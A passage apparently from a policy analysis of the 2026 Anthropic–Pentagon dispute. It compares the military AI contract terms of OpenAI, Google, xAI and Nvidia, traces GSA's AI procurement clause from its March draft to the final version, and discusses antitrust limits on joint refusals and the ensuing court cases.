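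In the principles, OpenAI also accepts that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in very sensitive settings, whereas in February it said it could verify independently that nobody had crossed its red lines. It plans to build up a kind of case law from individual decisions and promises to share it inside the company, but does not mention publishing it.

Duffy complained in March that "some men in a room" were setting the terms for AI in war. Voters have no more say in a deal between OpenAI and the Pentagon than they had in Anthropic's refusal, and OpenAI now partly concedes this. It supports legislation on the riskiest military uses and says companies should inform such decisions, "not make them alone." In November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still raised the question of which uses OpenAI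 wanted Congress to regulate.

### Did the deal calm things down?

Most of OpenAI's own requests failed, which counts against its claim to be calming the dispute. Hegseth signed the determination against Anthropic on March 3, the day after OpenAI announced its amendment. The Pentagon and Anthropic did not settle and were still in court in December. OpenAI also said on March 2 that the department planned a working group of labs, cloud providers and officials to discuss new capabilities and privacy. There seem to have been no reports since then that the group has met.

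The request for equal terms had a better result, though how much better is unclear. On May 1 the Pentagon announced that eight companies, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, had agreed to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use," DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Other companies could evidently get a deal, but not necessarily on OpenAI's terms. The papers that The Intercept obtained for Google and xAI contain no oversight section like OpenAI's, but the government had not yet released those two companies' agreements for classified networks, so the missing section is weak evidence that their terms differ.

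OpenAI's own relations with the department went well. It kept its contract, got extra language added to it within days and publicly criticized the designation without any known penalty. Its experience suggests that a company can openly disagree with the Pentagon if it has already accepted the clause the Pentagon cares about most. That experience does not show that OpenAI calmed the department's relations with the industry as a whole. The government has not nationalized a lab or used the Defense Production Act to compel one, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's deal is the reason.

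### Did signing weaken Anthropic?

Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that the labs could have "closed ranks" but instead let the administration "play them off against one another." In February, Anthropic had leverage mainly because the military had no other frontier model on its classified systems. Once OpenAI signed, the Pentagon could expect a replacement well within the six months it had allowed for removing Claude. It then had less reason to compromise or to grant OpenAI's request that it settle with Anthropic.

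OpenAI's announcement cannot have caused the break, because Trump and Hegseth had both acted before it, but the talks may have had an effect. Altman sent staff a memo on his approach the night before the deadline, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*, so officials probably knew by then that another supplier was close to a deal. It is unclear whether this made them bolder.

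Altman believed refusing to sign would have achieved little. He told employees that at least one other lab, which he assumed would be xAI, would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." If he was right, OpenAI's refusal would only have delayed Claude's replacement, and the military would have ended up with a supplier that set fewer limits. The signing also brought Anthropic some benefit, since some of the users who left ChatGPT in protest went to Claude.

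But instead of signing that night, OpenAI could have made its signature conditional on the Pentagon dropping the designation, or at least waited a few days. Its leverage was greatest just before it signed, when the Pentagon was about to lose its only frontier model for classified work. By its own account, OpenAI only "asked" for equal terms and a settlement with Anthropic, and it signed without getting either.

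## What the Pentagon agreed with other AI companies

OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms as OpenAI. The department then signed agreements with other companies, but most of those terms are secret. The ones reporters have obtained differ from OpenAI's, mostly in the government's favor.

### xAI and Google

xAI gave way before anyone else. By February 19, 2026, eight days before Anthropic's deadline, it had told the Pentagon that it accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). By February 23 it had signed an agreement for classified use of its model, Grok, as Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported. The text is unpublished. No press account mentions any limits, which is weak evidence that there are none. xAI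 probably had little to give up, since Musk had mocked other labs' approach to safety as "woke". The company was also competing in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, which OpenAI had entered only to turn voice commands into digital instructions.

Google signed on April 27. The wording of its contract is better known because The Information obtained parts of it, which The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarizes. The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". A further clause, quoted in Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, covers the two uses Anthropic had excluded. The military "should not" use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". Google gets no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must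 help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who had found some merit in OpenAI's March amendment, thinks the "should not" clause places no obligation on the Pentagon. Officials who ignored it would be doing something Google had discouraged, but would not be breaching the agreement. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, adds that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to intervene between the choice of a target and the order to fire. The clause is also ambiguous about whether the oversight condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, Google has discouraged mass surveillance only when it is done without such oversight.

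The clause on filters may matter more than the one on uses. According to an analysis in Lawfare, enforcement depends more on the technical controls a vendor can keep after deployment than on what the contract prohibits. OpenAI says it has kept those controls, while Google seems to have promised to loosen its own whenever they block something lawful. Bullock told Nolan that Google's deal also lacks the contractual guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI appeared to have, though he warned that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract could undermine it.

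A Google spokesperson described the deal as an extension of an agreement from the previous November and said the company still supported the "consensus" against both uses without appropriate human oversight. According to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported on the day Google confirmed the Gemini deal that the company had quietly left a Pentagon drone-swarm contest. There is no sign that the Pentagon punished Google for leaving.

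### Opposition inside Google

Google employees had tried to prevent the deal. More than 100 of them asked Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind, to refuse any military contract that crossed Anthropic's two lines. On the day of the signing, more than 600 employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to reject all classified work, whereas Anthropic had refused only work that crossed its two lines. They argued that promises about how the technology would be used would not be worth much, because Google could not find out what happened on a classified network.

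Many Google employees learned of the signing from news stories shared in group chats. One DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted Google would not give in. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to stop the deal and called the result "shameful". The letter drew about 1,000 signatures, by one researcher's estimate, but Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so.

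Opponents then turned to union organizing. In May, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind had backed a bid for union recognition. The vote did not include other employees. The organizers wanted Google to end the US and Israeli militaries' use of its AI, restore its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

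Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over the company's military contracts (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). On November 12, two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes between employers and unions, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. About 1,000 staff would qualify for membership (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout. None of this is known to have changed the contract.

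### The agreements of May 2026

Of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 1 announcement, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI and Google had already agreed to terms. The newcomers were Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", which is a generous description. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are important to the military mainly as cloud providers, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs, had not publicly released a model when Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked in July why the department had chosen it. The list is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how many leading labs gave up their limits.

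A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were still settling the details of their contracts (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The department described the uses only as "lawful operational", and Oracle (2026) similarly wrote "for lawful use".

More is known about Nvidia's agreement. According to a person familiar with it, cited in a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Nvidia would impose no usage policy or license term stricter than US law, and the Pentagon could use Nvidia's models to develop autonomous weapons. The Pentagon promised to respect Americans' civil liberties and constitutional rights, but the source described no way to check that it did.

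The same source said Nvidia had promised "full and effective use of their capabilities in support of Department missions". The Pentagon used those exact words when it announced what it expects of model developers in general, so the phrase may be standard in other companies' contracts too.

AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* describes an unnamed company's contract, which calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights. The second condition resembles Nvidia's, so both reports may describe the same agreement. If they don't, at least one other company obtained some language on weapons.

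Nvidia and Reflection also make open models, which a customer can copy and run on its own machines. The developer then cannot see how the customer uses the model, change it remotely or switch it off. For officials who worry about a vendor's "veto", this solves the problem more completely than any contract clause.

The known terms for classified work compare as follows:

| Company and date | Permitted uses | Stated limits | Do the limits bind? | Who controls the safeguards? |
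|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, by February 23 | All lawful use | None reported; text unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| OpenAI, February 27, with language added March 2 | All lawful purposes | Domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions, largely as existing law and policy define them | Partly, but the government interprets them; full text unpublished | OpenAI, by its own account |
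| Google, April 27 | Any lawful government purpose | Mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "should not" occur without appropriate oversight | Apparently not, in Bullock's reading; full text unpublished | Google, but it must adjust filters on request |
| Nvidia, May 1 | Any lawful use, including development of autonomous weapons | Civil liberties and constitutional rights | Only as far as the law already does; text unpublished | Unpublished, but Nvidia may add no usage policy |
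| Microsoft, Amazon, Reflection and Oracle, May 1 | Lawful operational use | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

Warren asked Hegseth for the full contracts, any changes the companies had proposed, and an explanation of any differences. She also asked whether the department had offered another company narrower terms that it had denied to Anthropic.

### Did the Anthropic dispute produce these terms?

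The central term, "any lawful use," came from a policy that predated the public dispute. Defense officials had been trying to widen the permitted uses since the fall of 2025, according to Bloomberg, and Hegseth's January memo made the term the rule for every vendor. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed by mid-February to remove their ordinary safeguards on the military's unclassified systems. xAI also accepted "any lawful use" for classified work before Hegseth had punished any company. The Pentagon would very probably have asked Google and Nvidia for the same term even if Anthropic had kept its objections private.

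The dispute with Anthropic sped up the Pentagon's dealings with other AI companies. In February, as its talks with Anthropic deteriorated, the Pentagon went back to OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency", one source told Axios. After the break with Anthropic, it needed replacements and recruited suppliers even faster.

It is less certain whether the dispute also hardened the terms. Axios reported in February that an unnamed person involved had acknowledged the fight was a useful way to "set the tone" with the other three labs. That shows what one person hoped the fight would do, but not that Google gave up anything because of it. Google's managers had reportedly told staff they would hold out, and they signed two months after Anthropic's designation, so the penalty may have frightened them. But The New York Times had already described Google as "close" to a deal on February 23, before the penalty,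 although a defense official disputed that. Nolan explains the April signing by saying that Google could point to the legal and business risks of refusing and to all the competitors that had accepted, either of which would have been a reason to sign.

The dispute seems to have softened OpenAI's terms. Axios reported on March 3 that its agreement looked to be "on thin ice" unless it dealt with domestic surveillance, and the two sides agreed on extra language after a public backlash. Anthropic had made surveillance the subject of a national argument days earlier, so users and journalists knew what to look for. But Bullock could find no equivalent guarantee in Google's later contract, and Nvidia's reported terms are looser still.

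Early drafts would answer much of this question, but none are public. If they showed, for example, that Google asked for binding limits in January and dropped them in March, the dispute would look much more important than if Google had never asked for them. Warren's request covers changes proposed during the talks.

### How a substitute changes the bargain

A simple example helps explain why Anthropic's limits lasted for about two years but no longer. The numbers are invented for illustration.

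Suppose a department values a model at 10 with the vendor's limits and at 12 without them. If no other model is cleared for classified work, switching costs 5. An unrestricted replacement is then worth 12 − 5 = 7, so the department keeps the restricted model, which is worth 10. Once another model is cleared, switching costs only 1, so the replacement is worth 11 and the department switches.

But if every vendor holds the same limits, the replacement is also worth only 10, or 9 after the cost of switching, so the department gains nothing by leaving. A vendor's limits are therefore worth more to the vendor when others share them, and a single unrestricted competitor can undo them by giving the department a reason to switch.

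The Pentagon broke with Anthropic, although in February 2026 it seemed to have no substitute for Claude and so should have accepted the company's limits. A senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, and another said competing models were "just behind" for specialized government work.

The most likely missing factor is the effect on other vendors. Suppose that giving in to Anthropic would lead two more companies to win the same limits, and that each of these concessions would reduce the department's payoff by 2. Accepting is then worth 10 − 4 = 6, which is less than the 7 from switching, so the department should break with Anthropic even while it still depends on the company. The Pentagon was negotiating with three other labs at the time. A senior official had also told Axios, in a remark quoted by Tech Brew, that Anthropic would be made to "pay a price for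 forcing our hand". Punishing Anthropic may discourage the next vendor from asking for limits, though it does nothing to improve a replacement model.

If the Pentagon really didn't want either of the excluded uses, it would have lost almost nothing if two more vendors had set the same two limits. A loss like the one in the example makes sense only if officials feared that another company would exclude a use they cared about.

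The Pentagon's dependence on Claude was also about to end. xAI had signed four days before the break, and talks with OpenAI were moving quickly. The Pentagon didn't have to stop using Claude on the day it designated Anthropic, because it gave itself six months and Amodei had promised to help with the handover. That promise made it easier for the Pentagon to leave and weakened Anthropic's position. It would have been hard for Anthropic to do otherwise, because threatening to cut off soldiers during operations would have confirmed what officials said they feared.

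Hostility toward Anthropic's leader may partly explain the break. On April 30, Hegseth told Congress that he was an "ideological lunatic". Officials who felt that way in February may have wanted to replace the company even if the switching costs outweighed the practical benefits.

### Could the labs have refused together?

Some employees saw that limits would be stronger if AI companies shared them. In late February, staff at Google and OpenAI circulated an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to stand with Anthropic on surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to The Decoder, more than 900 Google employees publicly asked the company that winter to support Anthropic's red lines.

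By then it was probably too late for all the companies to refuse together, because xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard. By refusing, OpenAI and Google could still have left the Pentagon with only xAI, which it had not yet tested in Claude's role. That might have given Anthropic more time or a better offer. A joint refusal has been harder to organize since May, because it would also have to include companies such as Nvidia that supply open models.

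Antitrust law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint refusal to sell except on agreed terms can count as such an agreement. The nearest precedent involves lawyers whom the city of Washington, D.C., paid to defend poor clients. In the 1980s, they jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott, although many people thought the fees were far too low. In 1978, the Court had refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected public safety.

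AI labs could argue that they were refusing certain uses, not fixing a price, and a court might examine such an agreement more fully than it would price fixing. But an executive who called a competitor to agree on red lines would be taking a real legal risk. Each lab can lawfully adopt the same limits on its own.

Even public statements can bring a lawsuit. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit isn't about military contracts, and the plaintiffs may well lose, but it is likely to make company lawyers more nervous about any announcement that sounds coordinated.

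Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most antitrust experts who answered the Chamber's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A waiver for safety research might not cover contract terms, and an administration that wants "any lawful use" has little reason to help its suppliers resist that term.

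Labs can be held to common limits without an agreement among themselves. The customer can set the limits, which is what OpenAI wanted when it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Congress can also impose them. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that in April the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a "five-second rule", meant to give a human operator enough time to judge an AI weapon's decision before approving it. A legal limit would apply to every vendor, so none would lose business by observing it. Competitors may also lobby for such a law together, because antitrust law generally protects joint petitions to the government.

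### Replacing Claude

The replacement took longer than the Pentagon had planned. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company's models were still not running on classified networks at the start of May, two months after it signed. Meanwhile, the military was using Claude in its operations against Iran, including through the Maven Smart System.

On September 10, Emil Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other vendors. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On October 5, more than a month after the original deadline, the department announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

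Other people familiar with the work told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before the announcement, for research, intelligence and operations against Iran (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). Several described it as embedded in Maven. Michael's account is hard to reconcile with theirs unless the remaining use was outside Maven, or he counted a system as moved once a substitute was available. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such models "are not just plug and play".

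The switch was evidently slow, but the Pentagon could manage it, partly because it kept access to Claude throughout. The Pentagon is probably now in a stronger position to negotiate with the next vendor that wants limits, because it has several suppliers and experience leaving one.

Michael says he would have wanted several suppliers in any case. In May he called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". In September he said relying on one model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because a different single supplier might have fallen behind its competitors. This is a sound argument for adding vendors but not for removing Claude, since excluding Anthropic left the Pentagon with one fewer model to switch to.

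Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the switch gave the military better or worse models. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but he had good reason to praise the replacements. A former senior defense official told the BBC that there had been concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools. Neither the department nor its vendors have published a comparison of how the models perform on classified work.

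## Government-wide purchasing rules after the dispute

On March 6, 2026, two days after Anthropic received its designation letter, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed adding an "any lawful" license to contracts through which many agencies buy AI. GSA dropped the license in its first revision of the proposal, although the Pentagon kept a very similar term in its own contracts. After a second revision, the proposal took effect in October as clause 552.239-7001 of GSA's purchasing regulation.

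### The March draft

GSA's March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have given the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use a vendor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. It would also have prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company that supplied the model. The clause would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms from either company.

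GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain a model or change its weights, the numbers it learns in training. A lab could therefore have kept the model's learned refusals but would have had to switch off filters and standing instructions that blocked lawful requests. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) read the ban in much the same way. Rozenshtein had thought the government's legal case would be weaker if it demanded a retrained Claude, and GSA's wording avoided that demand.

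The draft did not define "discretionary". It would presumably have allowed a filter that the law requires, but probably not a vendor's rule against mass surveillance of Americans, since Amodei complained that the law allows some such surveillance.

Another paragraph of the draft required vendors to report within seven days any change that weakened a model's "safety guardrails". GSA apparently wanted guardrails, but it also wanted to decide which lawful requests they could block. Baker Botts saw a practical difficulty, because the draft also required truthful answers, and developers often make a model decline a subject because its answers on that subject are unreliable.

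Vendors would also have found it harder to notice misuse. An "eyes off" rule would have let their staff look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. This protects citizens' records, but a vendor that had negotiated a limit on use would have had little chance of catching an agency that broke it.

The draft would have let an agency and a vendor agree to change the license and data terms for a particular order. Baker Botts still called the terms take-it-or-leave-it, because companies already in GSA's catalog would have had 60 days to accept the clause or lose their place. A vendor would have had to accept the broad license first and then find an agency willing to narrow it.

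### How the clause changed

The table's March column comes from GSA's text. The other two columns draw mainly on Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), a law-firm comparison published by Mondaq (2026), and clause text quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A large language model (LLM) is the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT.

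| | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | Final clause, September 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which contracts? | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which an LLM is a "material feature" and handles government data directly |
| Government's license | "Any lawful Government purpose" | Only the purposes and work defined in the contract or order | A license to use the LLM; no reported return to the March wording |
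| Refusals | None based on "discretionary policies" | Ban removed, according to Jenner & Block | No ban reported |
| Vendor's commercial terms | Clause overrides them | Clause overrides them | Clause overrides them |
| Truthfulness and ideology | "Commercial efforts" to follow "Unbiased AI Principles" | Contractor must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | Until the vendor fixes performance issues | "At any time" |
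| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four types of company | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited, including components | Contractor must "maximize" use of US-controlled LLMs | Same preference, plus disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
| Vendor's liability for shutdown costs | No cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | 25% of the affected order |

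### Does a ban on refusals survive?

The final clause almost certainly does not include the explicit ban on refusals. FedScoop's account, which quotes the clause at length, describes no such ban. Lawyers disagreed about whether the June draft still had the ban. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) listed a "no refusals" requirement among the draft's core obligations. Jenner & Block's reading is more convincing because the firm compared the two drafts provision by provision and cited the paragraph that replaced the license.

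A few provisions could still put pressure on a vendor that sets limits. The final clause overrides commercial agreements, which often include a usage policy. The effect depends on how the order describes the work. If an agency buys a model to summarize benefit claims, a ban on surveillance doesn't conflict with the contract. But an agency could describe the work as "any lawful purpose", and a vendor that signed such an order would have little contractual basis for its limits.

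The government can also stop using a model at any time, and it can test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry, legal director of EFF, says she doesn't know exactly what that phrase means. An official might apply it to a refusal that the developer regards as a safety measure. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the clause leaves "a little bit of room" for an agency to coerce a vendor, though less than earlier drafts. He welcomes the right to suspend use, because AI tools can behave unexpectedly.

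The new accuracy rule might preserve part of the old ban. Contractors must make reasonable efforts to configure the model "to respond to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", whereas the March draft had only required the model to be truthful when it responded. Read literally, the new wording covers whether the model responds as well as whether its response is accurate, so a lawyer could argue that a model set up to decline lawful analysis doesn't comply. This reading is strained, since the rest of the sentence is about accuracy, and "reasonable efforts" would leave the vendor plenty of room to defend itself.

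### Who has to comply

The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause binds the company that signs the GSA contract, even if that company only builds on another firm's model. Suppose a small firm sells an agency a document-search tool that runs on a large lab's model. The firm must report a security incident affecting government data within 72 hours and normally give 30 days' notice before it replaces the model. If the lab announces the model's retirement, the firm has five business days to tell the agency. The firm depends on the lab for most of this information and may have little power to demand it.

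The firm must also pass some of its duties to subcontractors that handle government data while they design, develop, deploy or run the system. This would normally cover a lab that processes the agency's prompts on its own servers, but not the developer of an open model that the firm downloads and runs itself, because that developer never handles the data. Nvidia had asked for roughly this. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," one of its executives wrote to GSA.

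The clause generally exempts products in which an LLM is incidental and contractors that use one only for their own back-office work. It applies to GSA's contracts, according to MeriTalk, so the Pentagon's direct agreements with OpenAI, Google and others keep their own terms.

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a rule change that can take effect before formal rulemaking is finished. GSA can rescind the deviation, and has promised another round of public comment before making the clause permanent.

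### Did the clause grow out of the Anthropic dispute?

The timing and wording of GSA's draft clause both suggest a connection to the dispute. GSA published the draft in the same week as the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic and used nearly the same phrase that Anthropic had rejected. Baker Botts called the link "direct" and argued that the clause "generalizes that demand into a standard contract term for every AI vendor". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) described the dispute as background to the draft but did not say it was the cause.

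However, GSA may have started drafting the clause before the break with Anthropic. *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) both report that the agency first circulated a draft in January 2026. Other law firms mention only the March version, whose text is dated February. If the January draft already contained the license, the public break on February 27 cannot have caused it, though the Pentagon's private demands, which began in fall 2025, could still have influenced it.

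Much of the clause draws on earlier federal policy. GSA took its definition of "American AI Systems" from an April 2025 memo on buying AI by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The clause's rules on exporting data stem from a policy, also reflected in the memo, of avoiding dependence on one vendor. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) traces the rules on unbiased AI to a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and an OMB memo that December. According to Edwards's *GSA Seeks Comments on Draft AI Data Safeguarding Clause* (2026), GSA said that an executive order and OMB memos had informed the June draft.

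These sources explain the rules on data, foreign AI and ideology much better than they explain the license. GSA's March text cites OMB or an executive order for several other provisions but gives no source for the license or the ban on refusals. Of these sources, the order on "woke AI" comes closest to explaining them, since officials who worry about ideology in AI may see some refusals as ideological. Hegseth's January memo matches the license more closely, although it applied only to the Pentagon.

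GSA would therefore probably have written most of the clause even if Anthropic had never objected. The license and the ban on refusals seem to extend the Pentagon's policy to civilian purchasing. It is unclear whether the dispute prompted GSA to include them or officials in both agencies were already working toward the same goal.

### Who objected, and what they got

GSA first sought comments through a blog about its contract catalog and allowed only 14 days for them. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that a purchasing policy with significant effects outside an agency must normally be open for comment for 60 days in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and that the short period might support a legal challenge. After strong criticism from industry, GSA extended the deadline to April 3 and postponed the clause. It published the June draft in the Federal Register, accepted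 comments until August 3 and held a public listening session in July. It received more than 75 comments that summer.

Contractors' most practical complaint was that they could not control the models they resold. BSA, a software trade group, complained that contractors could not "flow up" requirements to LLM developers. Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company selling a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, that company would have had to vouch for an AI provider whose standard online terms it could not negotiate. The risk was serious because OMB had declared compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", which could help someone bring a case under the False Claims Act. That law allows triple damages against contractors that bill the government falsely.

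By August, the main objections had moved beyond the license. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower version but called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC, 2026). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule. Four civil liberties groups, including EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected to the rules on unbiased AI.

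GSA met many of these objections in the final clause. It dropped most of the language on unbiased AI, tied subcontractors' duties to the data they handle and capped shutdown costs. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of the "unbiased AI principles". GSA also adopted something close to a test she had proposed for deciding which records of AI use count as government data.

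The companies did not get everything they wanted. The clause still overrides their commercial terms, and they remain responsible for models they do not control. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, said several parts "could hamper technology companies" that want to sell to the government.

### Why vendors did better in public

Anthropic rejected an "any lawful use" term and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Contractors objected to very similar wording from GSA, and the agency removed it in just over three months.

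Because many contractors objected, GSA could not solve its problem by replacing one supplier, and it depends on the companies that complained. The Coalition for Government Procurement, a trade association, says in its *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that its members account for a "significant percentage" of sales through GSA contracts. GSA also had less reason than the Pentagon to fear setting a precedent, since it was negotiating with the whole industry at once.

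The contractors' objection was also easier for officials to accept, because a reseller that says it cannot control another company's model is raising a commercial problem. Anthropic was saying that some lawful government uses were wrong or unsafe, and officials took this as claiming a right to judge their conduct.

Publishing the March draft probably helped too, because law firms could analyze it within weeks and tell their clients what to ask for. Nobody outside the talks could do that for the clauses Amodei and Michael were exchanging by email. GSA also had not threatened a particular company with a deadline, so it could revise its terms without appearing to give in.

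But GSA was giving up less than the Pentagon would have been, because it was buying software for agencies that mostly do civilian work, while the Pentagon was worried about a vendor interfering with military operations. The public process also did not exclude any use. GSA removed a license that would have overridden vendors' limits, but it did not add a ban on mass surveillance. Agencies will settle the scope of many uses in individual orders, which usually get no public comment.

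It is hard to know how much the comments mattered compared with the threat of a legal challenge. A GSA spokesperson said the revised clause "reflects that engagement" with the public, and the changes closely follow what commenters asked for. This is better evidence of public influence than outsiders have for most of the Pentagon's agreements.

### Should Congress set the limits?

Executive branch officials wrote both the Pentagon's term and GSA's clause. Baker Botts notes that GSA's boldest provisions in March rested on a general law about "economy and efficiency" in purchasing, without specific authorization from Congress. Having officials write the rules only partly answers the complaint that nobody elected Anthropic, because voters rarely see the contracts that contain them.

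Congress could instead decide what the military may do with AI. OpenAI partly endorsed this approach in its July principles, and the bills by Senators Slotkin, Schiff and Gillibrand would put limits similar to Anthropic's into law.

The "any lawful use" term would make such a law powerful. Suppose Congress prohibited the Pentagon from using AI to analyze Americans' location records bought without a warrant. That use would stop being lawful, so every contract with the term, including Google's and Nvidia's, would exclude it at once, without renegotiation. The law would also cover open models that their developers cannot switch off and systems that the military builds for itself, which vendors' red lines cannot restrict.

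A law on autonomous weapons would be harder to write. A permanent ban might outlast the unreliability that Amodei objects to, so Congress could give it an expiration date or lift it for systems that pass independent tests. Congress would also have to define human control. The proposed "five-second rule" is at least measurable, unlike the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". But an operator could wait five seconds and approve a strike without thinking, and a ship under missile attack might not have time to wait.

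A statute would not remove the problem of interpretation either. A useful surveillance law would have to cover the analysis of data as well as its collection, and give someone outside the Pentagon access to the records.

By April 2026, Congress still had not passed such a law. The annual defense authorization act would be an obvious place for one. The act for fiscal year 2026 already deals with AI in Section 1513, but Baker Botts describes that section as a source of security requirements for things like source code and model weights. Until Congress acts, even people who agree that it should decide can disagree about what a vendor ought to do.

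Congress could not protect vendors from retaliation just by limiting military AI. A company might still refuse a use that Congress had left lawful, and the Pentagon could punish it for refusing. Congress would need a separate rule, for example that rejecting a contract term is not in itself a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could object that a vendor's terms sometimes do endanger operations, but under such a rule it could still stop buying from that vendor, and could still designate a company a supply chain risk if it had evidence of sabotage.

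## The courts on whether a refusal is a security risk

Congress has not said whether the Pentagon may designate a company a supply chain risk for rejecting a contract term, so courts have had to decide under two existing laws and have disagreed.

### Why there were two lawsuits

On March 3 Hegseth designated Anthropic under both Section 3252, a military procurement law, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which other federal agencies can also use. Challenges under FASCSA must go directly to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit). But Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that an appeals court generally cannot be the first court to hear other kinds of cases.

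On March 9 Anthropic therefore challenged the FASCSA designation in the D.C. Circuit and everything else in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. There, Judge Rita Lin had three measures to consider: the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order to federal agencies, and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors.

The two laws are similar but differ in a few important words. The table is based on Lin's order and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

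| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
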